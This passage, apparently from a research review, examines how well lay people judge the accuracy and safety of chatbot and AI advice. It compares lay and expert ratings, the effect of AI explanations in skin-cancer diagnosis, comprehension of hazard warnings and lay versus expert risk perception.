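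The reference judgement had another weakness, because the four physicians knew they were marking a machine's answers. Shekar and colleagues later tested whether this mattered. Three of the four also marked the HealthTap physicians' replies, again knowing the source, and six other physicians marked both kinds of answer without knowing it. Each answer got three marks in each round, so total scores could range from 3 to 9.

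| Average score | Physicians' replies | GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, source known | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Accuracy, source hidden | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Completeness, source known | 7.29 | 6.29 |
| Completeness, source hidden | 7.43 | 7.23 |

When six new physicians scored the answers without knowing the source, the gap between GPT-3 and the physicians nearly disappeared. The new raters gave the physicians' replies almost the same scores as the first three had, so the first three probably marked GPT-3 down because they knew the source, not because they were stricter overall. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been sound. If so, lay people were right to accept them, and a d′ of 0.5 understates their ability to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice.

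This problem would be smaller for many household hazards. Whether a heater can stand one foot from the curtains is much less open to debate than how to treat a headache four years after a brain injury, which was one of the HealthTap questions.

GPT-3 is also long obsolete. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a smaller test of more recent systems, in which ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions like those patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three, with ChatGPT scoring best for accuracy, completeness and the right degree of urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

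That fits the earlier result, but ten people with an average age of about 25 could easily miss a modest difference. The physicians also flagged almost no invented facts, so the laypeople had fewer gross errors to find.

### A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how those reasons affect people who lack the knowledge to check them. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

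The lay part of the study had 623 participants without a medical background. After a tutorial, each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI system, which was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Depending on their group, some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

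Participants were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% of the time with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

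The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. Its overall benefit depended on how seldom the AI was wrong:

$$\frac{10 \times 13.4 - 2 \times 21.1}{12} \approx 7.7$$

If these two effects stayed the same, the benefit would disappear if the AI were right only about 61% of the time. The average effect matters to a patient who wants the best chance of a correct diagnosis. But a rater has to catch wrong answers, so the relevant result for rating is the 21 points that lay people lost when the AI was wrong.

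Three dermatologists also scored the quality of the explanations. When the AI's verdict was right, lay people followed written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was clearest when the explanations were poor. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* for MIT News, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made participants' confidence a weaker guide to their accuracy. If a developer kept only the ratings that lay raters felt sure about, those might therefore not be the most accurate ones.

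The explanations rarely described things that were not in the picture. More often, they applied real warning signs to faint or ambiguous features. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, explaining that one half did not match the other. That is a real sign of melanoma, but it is also true of some harmless moles. The garage answer also combines true statements with one wrong conclusion.

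Xu and colleagues attribute the effect largely to fluency. They argue that a coherent story is easier to absorb than a heat map and creates an illusion of understanding. This is plausible, but the experiment only compared having a written explanation with not having one, so it did not test whether a fluent explanation sways people more than a clumsy one that makes the same points. The medical details may have swayed participants, and the instructions given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

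The physicians' part of the study seems to show that expertise protects people from wrong advice. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Correct AI suggestions improved their accuracy a great deal, and wrong ones barely changed it. Unlike the lay participants, the physicians gained least from the written explanations.

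One reason wrong suggestions did so little harm is that the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students deferred to the AI modestly more than the physicians did, so practice seems to help.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both parts of the study, people in half of the conditions saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement, while the rest made a judgement first. The order matters for rating because raters normally start by reading the model's answer, which puts them in the same position as the people who saw the suggestion first.

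Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they misjudged every photograph that the AI misjudged. Showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. Xu told Columbia DBMI that the order affected physicians as well as lay people. Final accuracy across all the photographs was about the same in either order.

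The evidence for the order effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect of explanations. If the 153 physicians were split evenly across the eight conditions, each condition had about 19, so a rise of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference is also rough, because each participant saw only about two wrong suggestions. A physician who ignored the AI but could identify only one disease in nine would usually get both photographs wrong and so count as deferential.

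Deferential lay participants had been right less often on their own (65.8% of the time) than other lay participants (72.5%).

The participants could check the explanation against a photograph of the skin, whereas someone reading the garage answer has only the text and whatever they remember about engines and fumes. This suggests that persuasive explanations would do at least as much harm with hazards like this, but the study did not test that.

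### Choosing the better of two answers

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) studied preference ratings for answers about diet and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions for each subject and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, answer them. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer to each diet question, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. Ten lay users per subject, recruited online at about $12 an hour, and an LLM judge, GPT-4, also chose the better answers.

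| Who agreed with whom | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the LLM judge | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with the LLM judge | 80% | 80% |

When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist, its agreement with the real experts rose by four points and its agreement with lay users fell by the same amount.

The table does not compare lay users with experts directly, but it does limit how often they could have disagreed. There were only two answers to choose from, so a lay user and a dietitian disagreed whenever exactly one of them differed from the judge. Lay users differed from the judge 20% of the time and dietitians 36%, so they must have disagreed with each other between 16% (36 − 20) and 56% (36 + 20) of the time.

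Lay users could thus have agreed with dietitians anywhere from 44% to 84% of the time, and with psychologists anywhere from 40% to 80%. At the top of these ranges, lay users would have agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with one another.

If lay users' disagreements with the judge were unrelated to the dietitians', the two groups would agree about 58% of the time, only a little better than tossing a coin. This figure is a guess, and the difference between the groups may also be less reliable than it looks. Szymanski and colleagues report that lay users agreed with the judge significantly more than experts did, but all the choices concern the same 25 questions in each subject, and the gap between 64% and 80% is equivalent to four questions.

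When the experts explained their choices, they often said they had rejected an answer because it contained a false or harmful statement. One dietitian rejected an answer because it blamed a health risk on carbohydrates alone. Another objected that an answer for someone with diabetes didn't highlight the dangers of the ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms.

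The LLM judge often missed problems like these. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often found short answers clearer. Since lay users mostly agreed with the judge, they may have favored detail too. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that they agreed because developers train models on lay people's preferences. They did not test this, and a simpler explanation is that lay users and the judge both preferred GPT-4o's style.

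The experts were also an imperfect standard. Two dietitians would make different choices a quarter of the time, and psychiatrists marking chatbot answers have disagreed much more.

### What lay raters go by

In a follow-up study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians and five people who had received nutrition advice. Both groups wrote criteria for good answers to questions about a breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease (a long-term inflammation of the gut) and weight loss, first after reading only the question and again after reading three chatbots' answers.

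| Average number of criteria | Dietitians, before and after | Lay users, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | none |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | none, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | none, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 |
| Easy to understand | none, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 |

The lay users wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe. One dietitian read a weight-loss answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the researchers describe as potentially harmful, and added a rule against both. Lay users who had read the same answers asked for calorie figures and praised practical tips. These are reasonable things to want, but they would not lead anyone to reject the diet.

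The lay users also rarely asked for the chatbot to find out more about the person, while the dietitians ranked this near the top of their lists. In the audit by Draelos and colleagues, the most common problem that physicians found was a failure to ask for details. A rater who does not expect a chatbot to ask questions is unlikely to notice when it doesn't.

The dietitians also cared about clarity, and after seeing the chatbots' answers they wrote more criteria about understandability than the lay users did. The lay users' lists mostly lacked checks on whether the advice could hurt someone. With only five people in each group, the exact averages mean little, but a complete absence of safety criteria is harder to dismiss. It is still indirect evidence, because someone who does not write down "the diet must be safe" might recognise an unsafe diet.

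The study also covered mathematics teaching, and there too the lay users, unlike the teachers, wrote nothing about whether the concepts or the mathematical language were correct. So the pattern is probably not limited to health, and lay raters of advice about wiring or gas may also leave out the technical checks.

Length does not seem to explain why participants in the GPT-3 experiments preferred the model's answers to physicians' replies. GPT-3's high-accuracy answers averaged 44 words, its low-accuracy answers 40, and the physicians' replies 47. A more confident style does not seem to explain the preference either, because physicians who did not know the source judged GPT-3's answers and the physicians' replies about equally definite. Both length and confidence could still influence how lay people judge today's chatbots, whose answers can run to several hundred words and vary much more.

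Participants found GPT-3 easier to understand because, judging by the published examples, the physicians' replies contained typing errors, dropped words and medical shorthand, such as "PCP" for a primary care physician, while GPT-3 wrote in complete, tidy sentences. The replies did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, but the formula counts syllables and words per sentence, so it doesn't account for misspellings or muddled order. Ease of reading is the most likely reason for the preference, though the experiment did not vary it separately.

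In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians judged more accurate. Both patterns come from the same ten laypeople, so both are tentative. They suggest that lay trust sometimes follows accuracy, but that a rater who judges by readability alone could favour the worse of two ChatGPT answers.

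Lay people also respond to the supposed author. When Shekar and colleagues labelled high-accuracy GPT-3 answers as a doctor's work, trust averaged 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.10 when the answers were labelled as AI, a statistically significant difference. For low-accuracy answers, the averages were 4.09 and 3.93, a difference that could be chance. These two results don't show that participants sensed the errors and gave the doctor label less weight, because that would need a direct test of whether the label's effect differed between the two kinds of answer. Paid raters usually know that a model wrote the answer, so the supposed author matters less for their ratings than for the public's trust.

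### Gas, fire and electricity

These experiments covered illness, skin cancer, diet, mental health and mathematics teaching. None tested advice about gas, fire, electricity or household chemicals. Lay people showed a weak ability to judge medical accuracy, but they could be better or worse at judging advice on other subjects.

Lay people might be better at judging advice about familiar hazards. Many have cooked with gas or changed a fuse, but few have treated a collapsed lung. A rater who has heard since childhood that water and electricity are dangerous together will probably reject advice to use a hairdryer in the bath, however well written it is. But familiarity can also mislead raters, as it can with the open garage door. A rater misled in this way would be confident in the wrong answer, whereas someone reading about subcutaneous emphysema at least knows that the subject is unfamiliar.

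A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could take sound answers about generators, heaters, bleach and wiring, and make a second version of each with one dangerous change, such as a wrong distance or a missing warning. Experts would confirm that only the first version was safe. Each rater would see one version of each answer. The two versions would match in question, length and style and differ only in safety, a control the GPT-3 experiments lacked.

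The test should include some errors that contradict common knowledge, like the one about the hairdryer, and others that agree with it, like the one about the garage. If lay raters caught the first kind and missed the second, an average over both would not show this difference, which is the result a developer most needs.

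## How well do lay people understand warnings in the first place?

Researchers have long tested whether people understand ordinary warnings about chemicals, machinery and other physical hazards. Their results matter for rating hazard advice because someone who misunderstands a sound warning may well also fail to notice when a warning is wrong.

### From reading a warning to acting on it

The psychologist Michael Wogalter's communication-human information processing model divides the effect of a warning into stages. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) explains that a reader has to notice the warning, keep looking long enough to take it in, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply and then comply. The process can stop at any stage. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter)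 adds that the surroundings also affect the process, including the lighting, other text on the label and other people nearby.

A warning on a generator could fail at each stage:

| Stage | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Attention | The owner never looks at the label. |
| Comprehension | The owner takes "gas" to mean gasoline. |
| Beliefs | The owner thinks an open garage door lets out enough of the exhaust. |
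| Motivation | It is raining, and the garage is dry. |
| Action | The extension cord is too short to reach a safe place outdoors. |

Lay people have failed both to understand warnings and to believe them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Portable Generators; Final Rule; Labeling Requirements* (2007) required a carbon monoxide label on new generators in the United States. When a contractor tested a draft label with people with low literacy, some thought "gas" meant gasoline, and some did not understand "partly enclosed area". The final label describes carbon monoxide as "a poison" and forbids using a generator in a home or garage "EVEN IF doors and windows are open".

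The commission added those words about doors and windows when it dropped "partly enclosed area", because some people might otherwise have thought generators were dangerous only in fully enclosed spaces. Some users had apparently known about the carbon monoxide but thought an open garage door would protect them. Many of the deaths happened in garages with the door at least partly open. The garage answer therefore repeats a mistake that generator owners were making before chatbots existed.

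A paid rater goes through only part of Wogalter's sequence. Being paid keeps the rater attentive, though perhaps not to every line of a long answer, and the rater doesn't have to act on the advice. The rater still has to understand the answer and decide whether to believe it. Disbelieving a correct warning makes a reader less safe, but a rater may be reading wrong advice, which they should disbelieve. Comprehension tests measure whether people understand a warning, but not how well they decide whether to believe it.

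### How a comprehension test works

A comprehension test compares what people think a warning means with what its designers intended. For *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, Rostamzadeh, Abouhossein and colleagues (2023) showed 20 safety signs without captions to 2,310 construction workers in Tehran. An interviewer asked each man whether he had seen the sign before, what it meant and what he should do when he saw it. Three judges marked the answers separately and agreed about 95% of the time.

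The study took its scoring from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). An answer earns full credit if the person has certainly understood the sign, three quarters if this is very probable and half if it is probable. Answers that give the opposite of the intended meaning count against the sign:

$$\text{score} = p_{\text{certain}} + 0.75\,p_{\text{very probable}} + 0.5\,p_{\text{probable}} - p_{\text{opposite}}$$

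Each $p$ is a percentage of all answers. Other wrong answers, blanks and "don't know" score zero. If 60% of people certainly understand a sign, 12% very probably do, 10% probably do and 6% think it means the opposite, the sign scores 60 + 9 + 5 − 6 = 68.

The ISO pass mark is 67%. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has a stricter standard for safety symbols, Z535.3, which requires 85% of people to interpret the symbol correctly. It also allows no more than 5% to show critical confusion, which means reading a warning as its opposite or in some other way that leads to harm. A symbol that 90% of people understand and 8% read as its opposite would therefore fail.

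The separate limit exists because some wrong answers are much more dangerous than others. Someone who does not recognise a sign may hesitate or ask. But in research at Douglas Aircraft, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission cites, some people thought an X over a part they should not touch marked the place to touch. The commission had planned to use an X on its generator label but replaced it with a circle and slash. Some Latin American participants in an earlier test of charcoal labels had misunderstood the circle and slash too.

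### How workers score on hazard signs

Two other studies tested workers on signs they might see at work. In *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues (2023) questioned 68 cleaners at four Tehran hospitals. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, Gungor (2023) surveyed 139 people at a Turkish factory.

| Study | Type of question | Signs at 67% or above | Signs at 85% or above |
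|---|---|---|---|
| Rostamzadeh and colleagues, builders | Open | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Mehrifar and colleagues, cleaners | Correct meaning shown | 7 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Gungor, factory staff | Four options | 13 of 22 | 5 of 22 |

The only sign the builders succeeded on was "no smoking", at 89.4%. They scored 16.6% on "do not use this lift", which was one of three signs that exceeded the limit on critical confusion, along with "wear safety harness" and "falling objects". The test was hard because safety experts deliberately picked signs that workers seldom see, and the study excluded people who already knew about the signs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well builders understand the signs they pass every day.

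The cleaners' test was easier, but its results are harder to interpret. Most of the signs came from the GHS, the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System for classifying and labelling chemicals. The questionnaire printed a meaning beside each sign, and cleaners chose "correct", "incorrect" or "I do not know". If every printed meaning was right, as the description suggests, a cleaner who ticked "correct" every time would have scored full marks. There would also have been no wrong meanings to accept, and so no false alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

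The signs for flammable substances and environmental harm both scored 88.2%. Mehrifar and colleagues report the lowest score, 25%, for the skin irritant sign, which is important for people who handle cleaning products. But their counts for the four hospitals add up to 30 of the 68 cleaners, or 44%. Either figure is well below both pass marks, so the discrepancy doesn't affect how many signs passed.

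Gungor's factory staff averaged 66.6%, but guessing raised their scores. If everyone who did not know an answer had chosen evenly among the four options, the share who knew would be about 55%:

$$\frac{66.6 - 25}{100 - 25} \approx 0.55$$

Only 22.5% of staff chose the right meaning for the skull and crossbones, which marks toxic material. This was slightly worse than guessing, because 73% chose "danger of death". Gungor attributes the mistake to electrical panels in Turkey, which carried the skull with those words for decades. People who made this mistake would probably still keep away from a poison, though they wouldn't know to avoid breathing it. Misreading the sign for a defibrillator, a device that can restart a heart, is more worrying. Only 27% recognised it, and 41% took it as a warning that high voltage could stop the heart, so they might keep away from the device in an emergency when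 someone needed it.

All but seven of these people had received some training in safety signs, and 63% rated their knowledge of workplace safety as high or very high. Raters' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. This also applies to the people in the GPT-3 experiments, who found even low-accuracy answers easy to understand.

### What training adds

*Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* (Sathar, Dalvie and Rother, 2016) found that workers and consumers generally had low comprehension of chemical warnings. They usually understood the flame and skull symbols best. Among 150 Malaysian industrial workers, 99.3% understood the flammable symbol, but only 27.3% understood the one for compressed gas. When 115 South African farm workers were shown ten pesticide pictograms, only "wear gloves" was interpreted correctly by more than half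 of them.

The review describes two American studies in which people learned a symbol's name, read a sentence about it and heard about an accident where knowing the symbol would have mattered. After training in the 2003 study, participants aged 18 to 35 got 88% right and those aged 50 to 67 got 68%. In the 2008 study, the younger group got 43% and the older group 41%. Training improved comprehension in both studies, according to Sathar and colleagues, but only one of the four groups ended above 85%. A developer who gave raters a short course on hazards would have to test them afterwards to see whether it worked.

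General education doesn't reliably predict how well people understand warnings either. University-educated workers did better in the Malaysian study, but among the Tehran builders education made a significant difference only for firefighting signs, while experience on building sites made a difference for every type of sign. This is another reason to doubt that a degree in an unrelated subject helps a rater much in judging hazard advice.

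### Knowing the hazard and knowing what to do

People can recognise a hazard and still not know how to avoid it. *Comprehension of labels of hazardous chemical household products among consumers* (Roonnaphai, Na Chiangmai and Bunchuailua, 2025) tested both kinds of knowledge in 310 people in Bangkok. Participants matched GHS symbols to their hazards, then chose a precaution for each symbol in a multiple-choice test.

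| Hazard | Matched the symbol | Chose the right precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable | 79.7% | 64.2% |
| Acute toxicity (skull and crossbones) | 75.5% | 31.9% |
| Corrosive | 54.2% | 77.4% |
| Cancer or reproductive harm | 27.4% | 13.2% |
| Irritant (exclamation mark) | 15.5% | 42.6% |

For the skull, the right precaution was to avoid inhaling the vapour. Poisons can also do harm through the mouth or skin, so some people who chose a different precaution may have had a sensible reason. For corrosive products, more people chose the right precaution, wearing gloves, than recognised the hazard, but gloves are a fairly safe guess for any harsh cleaner.

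In Roonnaphai and colleagues' Bangkok study, only 13 of the 37 people who did well at matching symbols also did well at choosing precautions. Poor schooling probably doesn't explain this, since 71% of the whole sample had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers recruited whoever was willing to take part, so the percentages may not hold for Bangkok as a whole.

Some people can explain a written instruction correctly but not follow it. Davis and colleagues tested 395 patients at three clinics in a 2006 study of prescription labels, which Lin summarises for family doctors in *Tips from Other Journals*. Patients explained an instruction in their own words and counted out the pills they would take. The medical news site MDedge reports that 84% explained it correctly. Among patients with adequate literacy, 80% counted out the right number of pills, compared with 63% of those with marginal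 literacy and 35% of those with low literacy.

A patient can correctly repeat "two tablets twice a day" without working out that this means four tablets a day. Davis and colleagues accepted that the counting task may have tested arithmetic more than reading, and they did not observe what anyone took at home. Raters face similar arithmetic. If a chatbot gave the right concentration for a disinfectant but the wrong number of capfuls for a five-litre bucket, a rater would have to do the calculation to notice the error.

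Instructions with several steps are even harder to understand. *Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels*, a separate study by Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006), found that patients at every level of literacy understood single-step warnings better than multi-step ones. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports the same problem with a US label for an overdose antidote. 98% of consumers understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81% understood the whole emergency sequence. Advice about a gas leak or an electric shock is usually a sequence too, and a rater who checks the steps one at a time may approve each of them without noticing that they are in the wrong order.

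### What carries over to chatbot answers

The low scores for symbols cannot be applied to written advice, because a symbol's meaning is partly a convention that people have to learn, whereas a chatbot can write "do not breathe the vapour". In its generator rule, the Consumer Product Safety Commission noted that few safety symbols reach 85% comprehension, so they almost always need accompanying text. If 25% of cleaners recognise the skin irritant sign, that does not mean 75% of raters would misunderstand a sentence about skin irritation.

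In *Pictogram comprehension and medication-use literacy among undergraduate students*, Saramunee, Sungthong and colleagues (2025) tested 637 Thai students on both pictures and sentences. The students described the meaning of 30 medicine pictograms and got about 22 right on average. Fewer than one in five got at least 26 right (about 85%). They also judged ten written statements about people taking medicines, and for nine of these, more than 90% of students were right. Part of this difference comes from the format, because someone guessing on a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right.

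Readers can also struggle with text. In one study that Yang and colleagues reviewed, readers of three European medicine leaflets found only 75% of the topics they looked for and understood about 90% of those, so they found and understood roughly 68% overall. A chatbot's answer is usually shorter than a leaflet and responds to a particular question, so the relevant part should be easier to find.

Probability words are more likely to cause trouble in chatbot answers. Among 120 patients taking statins, those who read that a side effect was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average, while those who saw the equivalent numbers put it at 2.1%. For "common", the estimates were 34.2% and 8.1%. A chatbot that calls a reaction "rare" may therefore be accurate by the regulator's definition and still mislead its reader. A rater who understands the word the same way as that reader can't tell whether the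 chatbot has used it correctly.

The people in these studies are also not a close match for paid raters, who read and write for a living and presumably have adequate literacy. For raters, the 80% of patients with adequate literacy who counted their pills correctly is a better guide than the 35% of those with lower literacy, but that still leaves one in five who got the number wrong.

### Understanding advice that is wrong

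Passing a comprehension test does not show that someone could spot an error. Readers can learn about a hazard from a good label, but raters must already know about it to notice that an answer is wrong. For example, people who read the compulsory generator label learn that running a generator in an open garage is unsafe. A rater who has never seen that label can understand the garage answer fully and come away believing that it is safe.

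Failing a comprehension test is more informative, but only when the rater misunderstands the point on which the advice is wrong. Before the 2007 rule, generator warnings typically told owners to avoid confined spaces and provide "proper ventilation", without defining either. A rater who thinks proper ventilation means an open garage door would probably approve a chatbot answer that used the same vague phrase, without noticing that the essential detail was missing. But a cleaner who does not know what the exclamation mark means may know from experience that a product burns the skin, and would object to advice to use it without gloves.

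Saramunee and colleagues' test is closer to rating, because students judged whether the person in each of ten statements had acted properly. Five of the actions appear to be right and five wrong. On average, students rejected 94% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.2, compared with about 0.5 in the GPT-3 experiments. For example, 97% saw that a woman with a rash should not keep taking her medicine without consulting a doctor. About 18% of the students were studying pharmacy, but social science students still averaged 9.45 out of 10.

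This is good evidence that lay people can reject advice that breaks a familiar rule, at least when the advice is a single sentence with no persuasive explanation. The students did worst on a question about a man who took a medicine meant to be taken before meals and then immediately started eating. He had literally taken it before his meal, and 15% of the students got the question wrong.

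## How do lay and expert judgements of risk differ?

The wrong actions that the Thai students rejected mostly broke familiar rules. Whether other hazard advice is sound depends on how large the danger is. A calm answer is right if a toddler has licked a little washing-up liquid, because a small taste seldom causes more than an upset stomach, but it could be fatal if the toddler may have swallowed a button battery. A rater who misjudges these dangers could mark down the calm answer about the liquid and approve the one about the battery. Psychologists have measured how well people judge such dangers since the 1970s, first against death statistics and later against expert judgements.

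### Guessing how many people die

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave people in Oregon 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more. On average, 111 college students chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 77% for 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation.

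People could usually tell which cause of death was more common if it killed at least twice as many people as the other, with some exceptions. Asthma killed about 920 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but the students' average estimate was 1.5 times. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of students chose strokes as the more common cause of death.

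In another experiment, 39 students learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme estimates.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Electrocution | 1,025 | 586 |
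| Poisoning by a solid or liquid | 2,563 | 1,318 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so their estimates spanned a narrower range than the true figures. The estimates also depended on the death toll the students were given as a starting point. A second group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, including 88 deaths a year for botulism.

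Lichtenstein and colleagues found a second error. Among causes with similar death tolls, people gave higher estimates for dramatic ones, such as tornadoes and homicide, than for quiet ones, such as asthma and diabetes. The local newspaper had a similar slant. In 184 days of issues, it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, though suicide killed more people, and it reported no deaths from diabetes. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) disputes this second finding, arguing that the media are biased but people's minds are not. The dispute doesn't affect the first finding, the squeezed scale.

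Explaining the likely causes of the errors did little to correct them. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 badly misjudged pairs, along with the earlier average answers, and asked them to do better. One group also read about the likely causes, such as news coverage and vivid memories. About 54% of that group's answers were closer to the truth than the earlier average, compared with 52% for students who read no explanation. A developer who only warns raters not to let the news influence them should therefore expect little improvement.

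These results are only indirect evidence of how well lay people can rate safety advice. The students estimated deaths from electrocution, poisoning and fire at a little over half the true figures, and a rater who made the same error might think a warning about wiring excessive. But a rater can know not to throw water on burning oil without knowing how many people die in fires.

### Dread and death tolls

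A study from the same period, *Rating the Risks*, compared three lay groups (students, League members and members of a community club) with experts. Everyone rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. They gave the least risky item 10 points and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as that item.

League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while club members ranked it eighth. The experts considered nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did. They considered electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the lay groups did. All three lay groups thought home appliances and power mowers were relatively safe.

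For 25 of the items, the researchers found estimates of yearly deaths. The experts' ratings followed these so closely that they seem to have treated "risk" as another word for deaths per year. Lay ratings followed them only moderately. Lay people gave higher ratings to hazards that they dreaded and to those where a mishap would probably be fatal. They also took account of how bad a disastrous year could be. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, while an official safety study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. (The lay figure may include people who would die of cancer later, so the two are not quite comparable.)

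The researchers also asked about nine characteristics of each hazard, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether its effects are delayed. Two factors accounted for most of the pattern in the answers, and Slovic popularized them in 1987 as "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Hazards high in dread risk seem catastrophic and hard to control, while those high in unknown risk are unfamiliar, hard to observe or slow to take effect. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, but they saw ordinary electricity as familiar and much less dreadful.

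Most household hazards that people ask chatbots about resemble electricity more than nuclear power. A ladder, heater or generator kills one or a few people at a time, and its owner has usually used it safely before. If lay raters judge advice the way these groups judged hazards, they will worry too little about these ones.

### Intuitive toxicology

The most useful comparison for hazard advice concerns chemicals. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey published in full in 1992 (usually cited as Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, because Neil then published as Nancy Kraus). The respondents were 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. According to Slovic (2006), in *Intuitive Toxicology [United States]*, the record of the survey data, "chemicals" included household cleaners and medicines as well as pesticides,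 food additives and industrial substances.

The researchers spent almost a year writing questions that the public could understand and toxicologists would not find too crude. They asked about natural and synthetic substances, animal tests, medicines, and whether pesticides had caused birth defects in a region where people had used them. The most important questions were about dose. Toxicologists hold that any substance can do harm in a large enough amount and that a tiny amount of a poison may do none.

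The public's judgements of risk depended much less on dose than the toxicologists' did. Lay people tended to sort chemicals into safe and dangerous ones, and to think that even a small exposure to a dangerous one was almost certain to cause harm. Under half of the Portland sample, and under a quarter of a later national sample, recognised that exposure to a chemical that can cause cancer does not make a person likely to get cancer. About 30% of the public did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. That risk would mean about 25 cases over the lifetimes of 250 million people.

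Prescription drugs were the main exception. People know about overdoses, and they applied the idea of dose to medicines more readily than to other chemicals. They also viewed them fairly favourably, even though medicines can be very harmful.

*Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated much of the survey in Canada, with 150 toxicologists and a representative sample of 1,506 adults.

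| Statement | Toxicologists who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 66% | 60% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | 51% | 82% |
| Natural chemicals are not as harmful as man-made ones | 9% | 56% |

Ninety-four percent of the toxicologists rejected the statement that chemicals are either safe or dangerous with no in-between, and 84% rejected the claim that a person exposed to a cancer-causing chemical will probably get cancer some day. The Canadian public was much less sensitive to the degree of exposure, as the American public had been. The share who agreed differed by more than 20 percentage points on 17 of the 26 statements that both groups answered.

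A natural substance is not reliably less toxic than a synthetic one. The bacterium that causes botulism makes one of the most poisonous substances known. Toxicologists seem to agree. Packaging Digest's *Are packaging chemicals safe?* describes a survey of US toxicologists in which 10% thought organic or "natural" products were inherently safer, and 6% thought any exposure to a harmful chemical was unacceptable.

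The word "chemicals" probably suggests synthetic ones to many lay people, and people who fear chemicals tend to prefer natural substances in the products they buy. The survey's wording may therefore have made people sound more hostile than they would have if asked about a substance such as vinegar.

### Do people really ignore the dose?

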